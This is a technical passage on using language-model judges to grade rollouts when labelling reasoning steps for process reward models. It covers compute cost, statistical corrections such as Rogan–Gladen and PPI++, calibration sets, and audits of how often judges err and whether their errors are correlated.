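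The completer writes fewer steps as the prefix grows, but the judge still reads the whole solution. If every finished solution has ten steps and each prefix gets eight completions, the completer writes nine steps per completion from the first prefix, eight from the second and none from the last, for a total of 8 × 45 = 360 steps. The judge reads ten steps for each of the 80 verdicts, or 800 in total.

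Caching removes much of this repeated processing. Many systems can store a model's internal calculations for a piece of text and reuse them when another input begins the same way. The judge would then process 370 steps in all, the ten original steps and the 360 new ones, each only once. Caching does not reduce the amount of text the judge generates, and if each verdict includes a long explanation, generating the 80 explanations may take more computation than processing all the input.

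Searching for the first bad step saves more. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) uses a binary search on solutions with checkable answers. The method samples completions from the middle of a wrong solution. If any succeeds, it looks for the first error in the later half, and otherwise in the earlier half. In a ten-step solution, the search needs at most four rounds, or 32 completions and 32 verdicts. The method also stores old completions and searches them for errors, so it does not need a new solution for every search.

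Judge errors do more damage to a binary search than to a full set of labels, because one false positive sends the search into the wrong half of the solution. Suppose a solution has ten steps, no completion can succeed from step three onwards, and the judge accepts each wrong completion independently with probability f = 0.05. With eight completions per step, the judge accepts at least one wrong completion 34% of the time at any given step from three onwards. The search tests steps five, three and two, and finds step three only if the judge accepts no wrong completions at steps five and three, which happens 44% of the time. Labelling all ten steps would identify step three as the first bad one 66% of the time, provided steps one and two pass.

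Each stored completion is saved with the judge's verdict. If the judge wrongly accepted the completion, the error affects every later search that relies on that verdict.

Rules that adapt the number of completions also depend on the grader. Sun, Du and colleagues find that sampling completions accounts for most of the labelling cost. They begin with sixteen completions from the question and continue until more than ten are correct, so hard problems get more. A judge that accepts half of all wrong completions (f = 0.5) would reach that threshold after about twenty-two completions even if every one were wrong. The rule would then stop early on the problems that need the most sampling.

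*Athena* labels each step with both a weak and a strong completer and discards the steps on which they disagree. This uses more computation per label and leaves fewer labels. Comparing the two completers helps to detect steps whose label depends on the completer, but it would not reveal a mistake that one judge makes on both sets of completions.

The option that uses the least compute is to skip rollouts and have the judge grade each prefix directly, so ten steps need ten verdicts and no completions. Shen and colleagues propose this where rollouts take a lot of compute, and suggest using some of the compute saved to calibrate the judge or combine several judges.

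### Correcting a step's label

If a developer knows t and f, and they are the same for every prefix, the relation W = f + JV can be solved for V. The result is the Rogan–Gladen correction. Applied to a step whose observed share of accepted completions is Ŵ, it is

V̂ = (Ŵ − f)/J

The hats mark estimates. On average V̂ equals V, so the correction removes the bias. But dividing by J also magnifies the noise, and the variance becomes

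W(1 − W)/(N × J²)

For a judge with symmetric errors and a J of 0.516, 1/J² is 3.76. At V = 0.5, W is also 0.5, so the corrected label has 3.76 times the variance of an exactly checked one. Matching the variance from eight exactly checked completions therefore takes about thirty judged ones, and a ten-step solution needs about 300 completions instead of 80.

When the errors are symmetric, the variance grows by at least 1/J², and by more when V is near 0 or 1. Asymmetric errors can make the increase smaller or larger. Fiedler measured a J of 0.516 for the judge Mistral Large on mathematics answers by Qwen 2.5 7B, with a t of 0.947 and an f of 0.431. These rates give different numbers from the symmetric case:

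| True success rate, V | Exactly checked completions | Equivalent with symmetric errors | Equivalent with t = 0.947, f = 0.431 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 69 | 83 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 30 | 26 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 69 | 31 |

The lenient judge is the worse choice at V = 0.1, which is where a developer looks for bad steps.

With few completions, many corrected labels are impossible as probabilities. For the symmetric judge, f is 0.242, and the correction turns the nine possible results into these values:

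| Accepted out of eight | Uncorrected label | Corrected label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.47 |
| 1 | 0.125 | −0.23 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 1.23 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.47 |

Cutting these values off at 0 and 1 brings back some of the bias. A step that never leads to a correct answer would get an average label of 0.11, compared with 0.24 before the correction and 0 with an exact checker.

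The correction can make a single label less accurate. Fiedler notes that this problem is known in epidemiology, where Greiner showed in 2003 that a corrected estimate can have a higher mean squared error than a raw one. With the symmetric judge and eight completions, the correction without cut-offs raises the expected squared error at every value of V. Even for a hopeless step, where the bias is largest, this correction reduces the error only with nine or more completions.

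For a PRM, it is better to correct the scores after training than to correct the labels beforehand. A PRM trained on many uncorrected labels averages out much of their noise and learns an approximation of W. The developer can then apply the formula to its scores, which are less noisy than individual labels. Correcting afterwards also avoids a problem with cross-entropy, a common training loss. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025), for example, trains a PRM with this loss directly on fractional labels from about 200,000 solutions. Cross-entropy is designed for targets between 0 and 1. If a corrected label were −0.23, the loss would fall without limit as the PRM's score approached 0.

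The majority label needs only a different cut-off. V is above 0.5 when W is above (t + f)/2, so the developer can compare the share of accepted completions with that value. For the lenient judge with t = 0.9 and f = 0.384, the new cut-off is 0.642, which requires at least six acceptances out of eight. This lowers the chance of a positive label from 45% to 20% for a poor step with V = 0.3, and from 88% to 67% for a good step with V = 0.7.

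### Uncertainty in t and f

In practice, developers do not know t and f. They estimate them from a calibration set, a sample of completions that both humans and the judge have graded. Suppose this set contains m₁ acceptable and m₀ unacceptable completions. In the notation used here, the approximate variance that Lee and colleagues give for the corrected estimate is

[W(1 − W)/N + (1 − V)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + V² t(1 − t)/m₁] / J²

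The first term is the noise from the rollouts, and the other two come from the calibration set. Uncertainty in f matters most when V is low, and uncertainty in t matters most when V is high, so a developer who cares about bad steps should have humans grade more unacceptable completions. Lee and colleagues propose choosing the balance between acceptable and unacceptable completions after a small pilot. In their simulations, this method gave shorter confidence intervals than an equal split of 200 items.

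Errors in t and f matter more across many labels than for a single step. For the symmetric judge at V = 0.5, with 100 acceptable and 100 unacceptable completions in the calibration set, these errors contribute a standard error of 0.06 to one step's label, while thirty rollouts contribute 0.18. Rollout noise differs from step to step and largely averages out when a PRM trains on many labels. But the developer uses the same t and f for every step, so an error in f moves all the labels in the same direction and does not average out. With only ten completions of each kind in the calibration set, errors in t and f would contribute a standard error of 0.19.

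The formula also assumes that the calibration items are independent. A hundred completions from five prefixes contain much less information than one completion from each of a hundred prefixes, because the judge may repeat a mistake on completions that share a faulty line.

Lee and colleagues also compare using a fixed number of human grades to calibrate a judge, which then grades unlimited items, with using the same number to estimate the success rate directly. They give a condition for the calibrated judge to have the lower variance. If the judge's errors are symmetric, it needs a J of at least 0.71, or an accuracy of about 85%, whatever the success rate. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the general condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

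That comparison concerns one success rate, but step labelling involves millions, and humans cannot grade completions from every prefix. The judge saves money only if one calibration set can be used for many prefixes.

### Prediction-powered estimators

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects a judge without estimating t and f. It takes the judge's average over many items and subtracts the average difference between the judge's verdicts and the human grades in the calibration set. A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human grades instead:

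V̂ = human average + λ × (judge's average on the new items − judge's average on the calibration items)

The weight λ depends on how well the verdicts predict the human grades. If the judge is useless, λ is close to 0 and the estimate is close to the average of the human grades. The Rogan–Gladen correction has no such safeguard, because it divides by J, which is also close to 0 in that case.

Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples for any imperfect judge with a positive J. They also prove that PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest variance that any standard estimator can reach when each grade is either "right" or "wrong". Both results require the calibration items to be a random sample of the items under study.

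In simulations with 2,000 items and a judge with t = 0.6 and f = 0.4, Chen and colleagues found that Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. They then estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, using human grades for a tenth of the comparisons. The 90% intervals had average widths of 0.27 to 0.30 with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen, so the Rogan–Gladen intervals covered most of the possible win rates.

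For example, suppose humans grade 100 completions from a population with a success rate of 0.5, and the symmetric judge grades those and 900 more. The human grades alone have a standard error of 0.050. PPI++ lowers it to 0.044, about what thirty more human grades would achieve. Rogan–Gladen has a standard error of 0.089 on the same data, so the developer would do better to use the human grades alone.

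PPI++ is hard to apply to single steps because the calibration completions would have to come from the same prefix. If humans graded enough completions from every prefix, there would be little need for a judge. The alternative is to calibrate on completions from other prefixes, but Fiedler proves that this removes the advantage of PPI++. To stay unbiased, PPI++ must then set λ to 1/J, which turns it into the Rogan–Gladen formula.

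Using plain PPI with a pooled calibration set would give biased labels. A judge with f = 0.3 and t = 0.9 accepts 60% of completions in a calibration set where half are acceptable, so PPI subtracts 0.1 from every label. A step from which no completion succeeds then gets 0.2 on average instead of 0, and a step from which every completion succeeds gets 0.8 instead of 1. Lee and colleagues found this bias in simulations where the calibration set had a different success rate from the test set. Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased because it requires only that t and f stay the same. In step labelling, V differs from prefix to prefix, so almost every prefix has a different success rate from the pool.

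Prediction-powered estimators are still useful for averages over many steps. A developer could use PPI++ to estimate the mean success rate across a whole dataset or all steps of one kind from a random sample of human-graded completions.

### When a developer reuses a calibration set

Rogan–Gladen can share one calibration set among many prefixes only if the judge's error rates really are the same for all of them. Suppose the developer uses t and f, but the true rates for a prefix s are t(s) and f(s). With many completions, the error in the corrected label is

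[V(t(s) − t) + (1 − V)(f(s) − f)] / J

Fiedler derives this expression for a developer who calibrates a judge on one model's answers and applies the correction to another's. Dividing by J magnifies any mismatch. With a J of 0.516, a hopeless step whose f is 0.1 higher than the developer assumes gets a corrected label of 0.19 instead of 0.

Fiedler simulated the effect for two models whose true accuracies differed by 0.05. The judge's J was 0.3 for one model and up to 0.6 for the other. When J differed most between the models, the Rogan–Gladen estimate with shared calibration was more biased than the raw verdicts, and its confidence intervals contained the true value less often.

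The biology comparison, where raw verdicts from Mistral Large put the two models in the wrong order, shows the same problem with real answers. Fiedler tried several corrections to the estimated difference in accuracy, Gemma 3 12B minus Qwen 2.5 7B:

| Method | Estimated difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on Qwen only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
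| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, calibrated on each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing the calibration set more than doubled the reversal and kept the interval far from the true value. Separate calibration removed the false confidence, but J for Gemma's answers was only 0.09, so the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ gave the correct direction but overestimated the difference.

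Fiedler treats a small measured difference in J as necessary but not sufficient for sharing a calibration set, because the correction can still be poor when that difference is small. On mathematics questions, the two models' true accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. J was moderate for both (0.40 and 0.52), and the confidence interval for the difference in J included zero. Rogan–Gladen with shared calibration still made Gemma appear 8.9 points worse, with an interval that excluded zero.

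### Why one correction cannot repair prefix-dependent errors

Using a single t and f applies the same linear correction to every label. If J is positive, the correction is increasing, so it preserves the order of the labels, even where the judge's errors have ranked a bad step above a good one.

It can also widen the gap between them. Suppose a calibration set for the tenant example contains equal numbers of completions from the two prefixes. Two-thirds of the unacceptable completions come from the wrong but convincing step, so the pooled f is 0.467. The pooled t is 0.8 and J is 0.333.

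| | Sound step | Wrong but convincing step | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate, V | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Judged success rate, W | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Corrected label | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.40 |

The correction makes the average over the two steps exactly right, but it also triples the wrong step's lead over the other step, from 0.08 to 0.24. A developer who checked only the average would conclude that the correction had worked.

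Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for different kinds of item, such as short and long responses, and correcting each group with its own rates. For rollouts, the groups would have to be based on whatever affects the judge's error rates. In the tenant example, grouping by whether the text cites a statute would help, but grouping by length would not if both steps were equally long. Each group needs its own human grades, so ten groups of 200 completions would require people to grade 2,000 completions.

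Chen and colleagues outline a more flexible version, in which a model predicts the human grade from the verdict and the item's features, but they leave its development to future work. Such a model could correct a shared error only if the features revealed it and the human-graded sample contained enough cases to learn from.

A smaller human-graded sample can at least detect that f differs between kinds of step. If f is 0.2 for one kind and 0.6 for another, twenty unacceptable completions of each kind, all from different prefixes, would show a statistically significant difference about four times in five. But the developer must already suspect which kinds to compare. In the fraction problem, the judge fails only on completions that repeat one particular algebra mistake, and a random calibration set might contain none of them.

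## Audits: how often judges err, and whether their errors repeat

Researchers have looked for random and repeated judging errors by running judges several times on the same text, comparing verdicts with human labels, and comparing judges with one another.

### Noise between repeated verdicts

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, score answers to 29 tasks on a scale from 1 to 10, fifty times per answer. Differences between questions accounted for 55.3% of the variance in scores. The other 44.7% lay within questions, and Yagubyan attributes it to randomness in the judge. When the same judges picked the better of two answers fifty times, an average of 13.6% of their picks differed from their most common choice.

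Judge scores look far steadier in *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models for German public administration. GPT-4o-mini scored samples of 200 items ten times on each of four measures, such as whether an answer is faithful to its source. The 95% confidence intervals for the mean scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide on a scale from 0 to 1.

The two studies found similar amounts of noise in a single score. Yagubyan's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points within a question, or 0.067 of the scale's nine-point range. Repeated scores for one item in MÖVE had a standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054. Some of the difference may come from temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model samples its output. It was 1 in Yagubyan's main experiment and 0 in MÖVE.

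The headline figures differ because they compare this noise with different things. Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4, so little of the variation in scores came from real differences in quality. If the answers' quality had varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same noise would have made up about 8% of the variance. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues more generally that a reliability statistic can depend more on the responses than on the judge. In one of its examples, the judge has a reliability of 0.52, and a scorer that never errs would get the same figure.

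The 44.7% may also include more than noise. The two judges' own reliability figures imply noise shares of only 23% and 42%, so differences between the judges or between the two answers may have raised the pooled figure.

Dalerci and colleagues averaged over many items. A standard deviation of 0.05 on one item falls to 0.0035 on the mean of 200, giving an interval about 0.014 wide. A step's label is based on perhaps eight completions. If the label were the mean of their scores, verdict noise in either study would contribute a standard error of about 0.02, compared with 0.18 from sampling completions when V is 0.5. If the developer instead uses each score to accept or reject a completion, noise matters mainly for completions near the pass mark.

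A developer can remove much of this noise without collecting more verdicts by setting the judge's temperature to 0. In Yagubyan's tests, the share of picks that went against the majority then fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

A judge's average can be stable even when its verdicts on single items are inconsistent. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed judges pairs of answers to 650 questions in both orders and counted how often the preference changed. The overall rate for two Qwen judges had a variance below 0.00001 over ten runs. But on the harder of two test sets, even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of cases. One model wrote all the answers in that set, just as one completer writes all the rollouts from a prefix. Some of the inconsistency came from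 answer order, which doesn't matter when a judge grades completions one at a time.

### Stable verdicts can be wrong

*LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that research everyday and work problems, compared eleven judge configurations on 402 criteria that people had also graded. Gemini 3.5 Flash without reasoning gave the same verdict in all three runs on 99.0% of the criteria, but its accuracy was 75.62%. It must therefore have been wrong in all three runs on more than 23% of the criteria, and repeating the verdict could not have corrected those errors.

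Repeating the judging also helped a less consistent judge very little. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with high reasoning effort and its default temperature, averaged 81.43% accuracy in single runs and reached 81.84% by majority vote over three runs, a gain of 0.4 points for three times the judging cost.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) separated noise from lasting differences between judges. Twelve judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, each scored 977 Brazilian exam-practice essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

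| Source of variance | Share of variance | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays and essay topics | 60.2% | Nothing, since this is mostly what the scores should measure |
| A judge's overall strictness | 16.7% | Calibration against human scores |
| A judge's reaction to particular essays or topics | 15.3% | A different judge, or several |
| Repeated scoring by the same judge | 7.8% | More verdicts |

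Lasting differences between judges made up 32.0% of the variance, about four times as much as the noise. Sunkavalli writes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". The 32.0% excludes mistakes that all twelve judges share, which count as real differences between essays.

Calibration corrected only some of the errors. The cheap judge Nova Lite was so strict that, with a pass mark of 600, it failed 56% of all essays despite their passing human scores. Shifting its scores by an amount estimated from 100 human-scored essays cut this to 10%, but the judge then wrongly passed another 16%, so about a quarter of the verdicts were still wrong. A single correction to step labels would likewise remove only some of the errors.

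Calibration can also go out of date when the judge is updated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who has estimated t and f for the old version would need new human grades, or at least a check on the old ones.

A judge's standards can affect all the completions from a step. In MÖVE, GPT-4o-mini marked an answer as unfaithful to its source unless the source stated the causal link explicitly, even if the answer matched the reference exactly. Llama 3.3 70B accepted reasonable inferences. If a sound step led most completions to infer such a link, GPT-4o-mini would tend to reject them, which would give the step a low label. Across the whole sample, scores from three different judges varied two to four times as much as repeated scores from one.

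### Lenient on solutions, strict on essays

The direction of a judge's errors determines which steps get the wrong label. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of the automatic graders that developers use in reinforcement learning. They found that rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while language models lean towards accepting wrong ones. They report error rates for three graders of mathematics, from which the last two columns follow:

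| Grader | t | f | V needed for a positive majority label, with many completions | Hopeless steps marked correct by the any-success label, with eight completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0.896 | 0 | 0.56 | 0% |
| Language model as judge | 0.838 | 0.336 | 0.33 | 96% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a trained reward model | 0.608 | 0.020 | 0.82 | 15% |

The first two graders marked solutions from the test set MATH-500. The reward model's f was measured on correct solutions that researchers had corrupted, so f may be higher on mistakes that a completer makes naturally.

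Two other studies found the same leniency. In *CLUE* (2025), GPT-4o often accepted incorrect solutions to competition problems. It scored better on solutions by a stronger model, mainly because more of those were correct. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) checked GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as a proof verifier and found 13 errors. In ten of them, the model had accepted a solution that left out an important step. A judge with this weakness would not penalise the gaps in reasoning that a PRM for proofs should detect.

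Judges are often stricter than human graders when grading quality on a scale. Eleven of Sunkavalli's twelve judges scored the Brazilian essays lower than human graders did, and all eleven judges that also scored English essays were stricter than trained raters. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on essays, dialogues and other responses. On six of seven sets with graded scales, all three judges scored lower than people. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria didn't mention.

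The type of task may explain much of the contrast. A judge that misses the mistake in a solution has little reason to reject it, whereas an essay always has faults to mark down. With a graded scale, the developer can also offset uniform strictness by lowering the pass mark, but this would work less well if strictness varied with quality. On two of the four sets of English essays, Sunkavalli's judges were harsher on good essays than on poor ones, which shrinks the differences in their scores, much as a low J does.

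Zhou and colleagues observed that judges tend to reject correct solutions to hard problems, and this tendency can be strong. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge without reference answers that rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% to the easiest quarter. On the hardest problems, t is therefore 0.51. Even if every one of many completions from a step succeeded, the judge would accept only about 51% of them, barely enough for a positive majority label.

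### When the completer and the judge are related

A judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed. In a second dataset of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. Models from the same company and pairs of more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often.

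Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. These judges inflated the accuracy of weaker models, and in several cases the inflation was largest for models from the same company. They underestimated the accuracy of stronger models, because they marked a correct answer as wrong whenever their own answer was wrong. The formula for W predicts the same pattern.

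For a judge of this kind, f has two parts:

f = (chance that the judge is also wrong when the completion is wrong) × (chance that they then give the same answer)

If the judge is wrong on half of the questions that the completer gets wrong, then f is 0.30 with the average agreement of 60%. Two closely related Llama models in the study agreed on 97% of their shared errors, which would raise f to 0.49. Related models probably also fail on more of the same questions. If the judge were wrong on 90% of the questions that the completer gets wrong, f would be 0.87 with 97% agreement.

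In rollouts, this would favour steps that lead the completer into a mistake typical of its model family, much as in the fraction problem.

However, the judges in Kim and colleagues' experiment answered the questions themselves without reading anyone's reasoning. A judge that checks an answer against a source may be less prone to this bias. Dalerci and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 on their own and other models' outputs, and found no statistically significant evidence that any judge favoured its own. That test used only 40 outputs from each judge per measure, so it could have missed a small bias.

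Choosing a judge from a different family than the completer is still sensible. But models from different companies make many of the same errors, so a developer also needs to measure f on the completer's own mistakes.

### Why nine judges can be worth only two

A panel of judges can average out the errors that are peculiar to each one. How much it helps depends on the correlation between their errors. Suppose n judges have errors with the same variance, σ², and every pair has the same correlation, ρ. The variance of their average error is

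σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

The average of m independent judges would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0, n judges are worth n. If ρ is 1, they are worth one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had also labelled. An error was any verdict that differed from the human majority. The mean correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth

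9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.128 = 2.18 independent judges

With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was 72.0% accurate, and the best single judge was 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting the judges by their accuracy, or estimating each judge's error pattern statistically, hardly helped. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of the items. Kohli calculates that this figure would have been about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

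Some of these items are ambiguous, and people disagree about them too. But even on the items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the panel's effective number of judges was still only 2.67. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, raising the correlation to 0.456 and lowering the effective number to 1.94.

### Newer judges share more of their errors

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found even stronger correlations among some of the best models of 2026. The judges had to pick the better of two responses. The figures below are for the same 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for judges:

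| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Mean error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

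The three leading models from different companies made fewer errors than the open models, but more of those errors coincided. The effective number measures how much independent information a panel adds. Mixing strong and weak models gave the highest effective number but not the most accurate vote, so a developer shouldn't choose judges by that number alone.

Labelling steps with a panel of the three leading models would take three times as many verdicts as using one model. On these pairs, the panel would be about one point more accurate than its average member. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the panel's vote was 68.0% accurate, while its members averaged 71%.

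Rao and Callison-Burch found similar overlap when judges grade one criterion at a time, which is closer to accepting or rejecting a completion. They looked at the most confident errors of Jev, a classifier that chooses between fixed answers without writing any text. Of the language models' verdicts on those items, 96.0% repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with an expected 50.3% if the errors were independent. Larger models from the same three companies also repeated Jev's errors.

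This overlap also limits the gain from having a cheap judge grade everything and pass its uncertain verdicts to a stronger one. Even with the best possible thresholds, such combinations with Jev beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, so they are mainly useful for saving money.

In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote grading instructions to make them clearer, without access to human labels. Five judges then agreed more with one another, but no more with people. A developer who uses agreement to decide which step labels to keep could therefore keep many that the judges got wrong in the same way.

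### Panels that solve the problem themselves

Agreement between models works much better in *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), where the models solve the problems themselves instead of grading solutions. Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each solve a problem once, and the method uses their most common answer to select one of twelve candidate solutions. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, it selected a correct solution for 56.7%, the highest score possible with those candidates. A model that scored its own candidates reached 30.0%.

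Liu also compared the panel with four trained verifiers, including two PRMs. The panel matched the best verifier on MATH-500 and beat all four on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

The results differ from Kohli's largely because of the number of possible wrong answers. A mathematics problem has many, so models that all fail tend to give different ones. A judge that can only accept or reject has just one way of being wrong. Liu's model captures this with s, the probability that a wrong answer is the most common wrong answer. The chance that all M models agree on that answer is

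s^M × (chance that all M models are wrong)

Suppose four models are each right 80% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.4. Under Liu's model, all four are wrong on 5.0% of problems. If s is 0.3, they all give the same wrong answer on 0.04% of problems. For accept-or-reject verdicts, s is 1, so they all give the same wrong verdict on the full 5.0%.

The measured rate of unanimous error also depends on the task. It was 0.4% on MATH-500, 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test where wrong answers are limited to a few options.

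A developer without reference answers could use such a panel to create them, then label steps with an ordinary answer checker. The panel never sees the solution, so a convincing wrong step cannot influence it. If the panel's answer is wrong, though, the labels throughout that problem will favour steps that lead to the wrong answer. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, so it would not work for a lesson, a report or most proofs.

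### Errors across completions that share a prefix

Rollout labels depend on how often one judge repeats a mistake across different completions from the same prefix. No published study appears to have measured this for language-model judges. The audits above instead repeat a verdict on one text, compare judges on the same items, or compare models on the same questions.

The closest figure, which Gupta and Joshi cite, is for answer checkers. When a model wrote eight solutions to each problem, the checker's failures had an intraclass correlation of 0.53, meaning that about half of the variance in failures was between problems. By the formula for panels, eight verdicts with that correlation carry as much information as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53), or 1.7, independent ones. The solutions to each problem shared the question but no steps, and differences in the problems' difficulty may explain part of the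 correlation. A shared faulty step could make a judge's errors more alike, but we can't tell from this figure by how much.

An ordinary audit can miss the problem completely. Consider two judges that both accept 30% of unacceptable completions on average. One has the same f for every prefix. The other has an f of 0.1 for three-quarters of prefixes and 0.9 for the rest, where a convincing mistake misleads it. The table compares their majority labels for steps from which no completion succeeds:

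| | Same f everywhere | Errors concentrated in some prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Average f | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Correlation between errors on two completions from one prefix | 0 | 0.57 |
| Hopeless steps labelled positive, 8 completions | 6% | 25% |
| Hopeless steps labelled positive, 64 completions | under 0.1% | 25% |

A test with one completion per prefix would give both judges the same f. Running each judge several times on the same completions would not distinguish them either.

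Researchers could use mathematics problems with known answers to measure how correlated a judge's errors are across completions from the same prefix. They would sample completions from several hundred prefixes, keep the wrong ones, and have the judge grade them without the reference answer. Two wrong completions per prefix would be enough to estimate the correlation, but more would help identify which steps mislead the judge.

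## How rollout labels compare with human and direct judge labels

Rollout labels can be wrong about a step even when the grading is perfect. Comparing them with a careful human annotator's labels on mathematics problems with known answers shows how often this happens, because an exact checker grades the answers without error. Any disagreement then comes from the small number of completions or from the difference between V and step quality.

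### A repaired mistake and a wasted good step

*Athena* gives an example of a completer that repairs a mistake. Two perfect squares, x² and y², differ by 133, and the task is to find their smallest possible sum. The solution correctly writes (x + y)(x − y) = 133 but factors 133 as 13 × 10, which is 130. A weak completer continues from there and gets fractions for x and y. Because x and y must be whole numbers, a strong completer tries other factors, finds 19 × 7 and reaches the correct answer, 205. If one of eight completions does this, the any-success label marks the faulty step correct.

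Rollouts can also cause a correct step to be labelled incorrect. Suppose the solution had correctly factored 133 as 19 × 7. A weak completer might find x = 13 and y = 6, then add the numbers instead of their squares and answer 19. If later mistakes lead all eight completions to wrong answers, the factoring step gets labelled incorrect.

### ProcessBench

Researchers often test PRMs on *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to mathematics problems from four sources, ranging from the grade-school set GSM8K to the olympiad-level set Omni-MATH. A PRM has to find the first step that contains an error, or conclude that there is none. Steps after the first error don't count, because it is unclear whether valid algebra on a wrong number is correct.

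Three experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked each solution, and up to two more joined if the first three disagreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three experts agreed, so the benchmark leaves out many of the hardest cases.

If a PRM finds the first error in a share a of the faulty solutions and passes a share b of the sound ones, its score is the harmonic mean of the two:

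F1 = 2ab/(a + b)

A PRM that passes everything scores 0, because a is 0.

The benchmark also shows how often solutions with correct final answers contain a bad step. An exact checker accepts all of these solutions, but the experts found an error in 3.5% of them for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH.

### The Qwen team's comparison

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives the most direct comparison of labelling methods. The team labelled the same 860,000 responses in two ways. First, they sampled eight completions per step and applied the any-success rule. Second, they had the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct read each response and judge its steps directly.

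They trained a PRM on each set, another on PRM800K (the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues released), and another on the public Math-Shepherd data. The table gives each PRM's F1 on the four parts of ProcessBench and its accuracy when picking one of eight candidate solutions.

| Source of labels | Samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
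| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts, Qwen data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Direct judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
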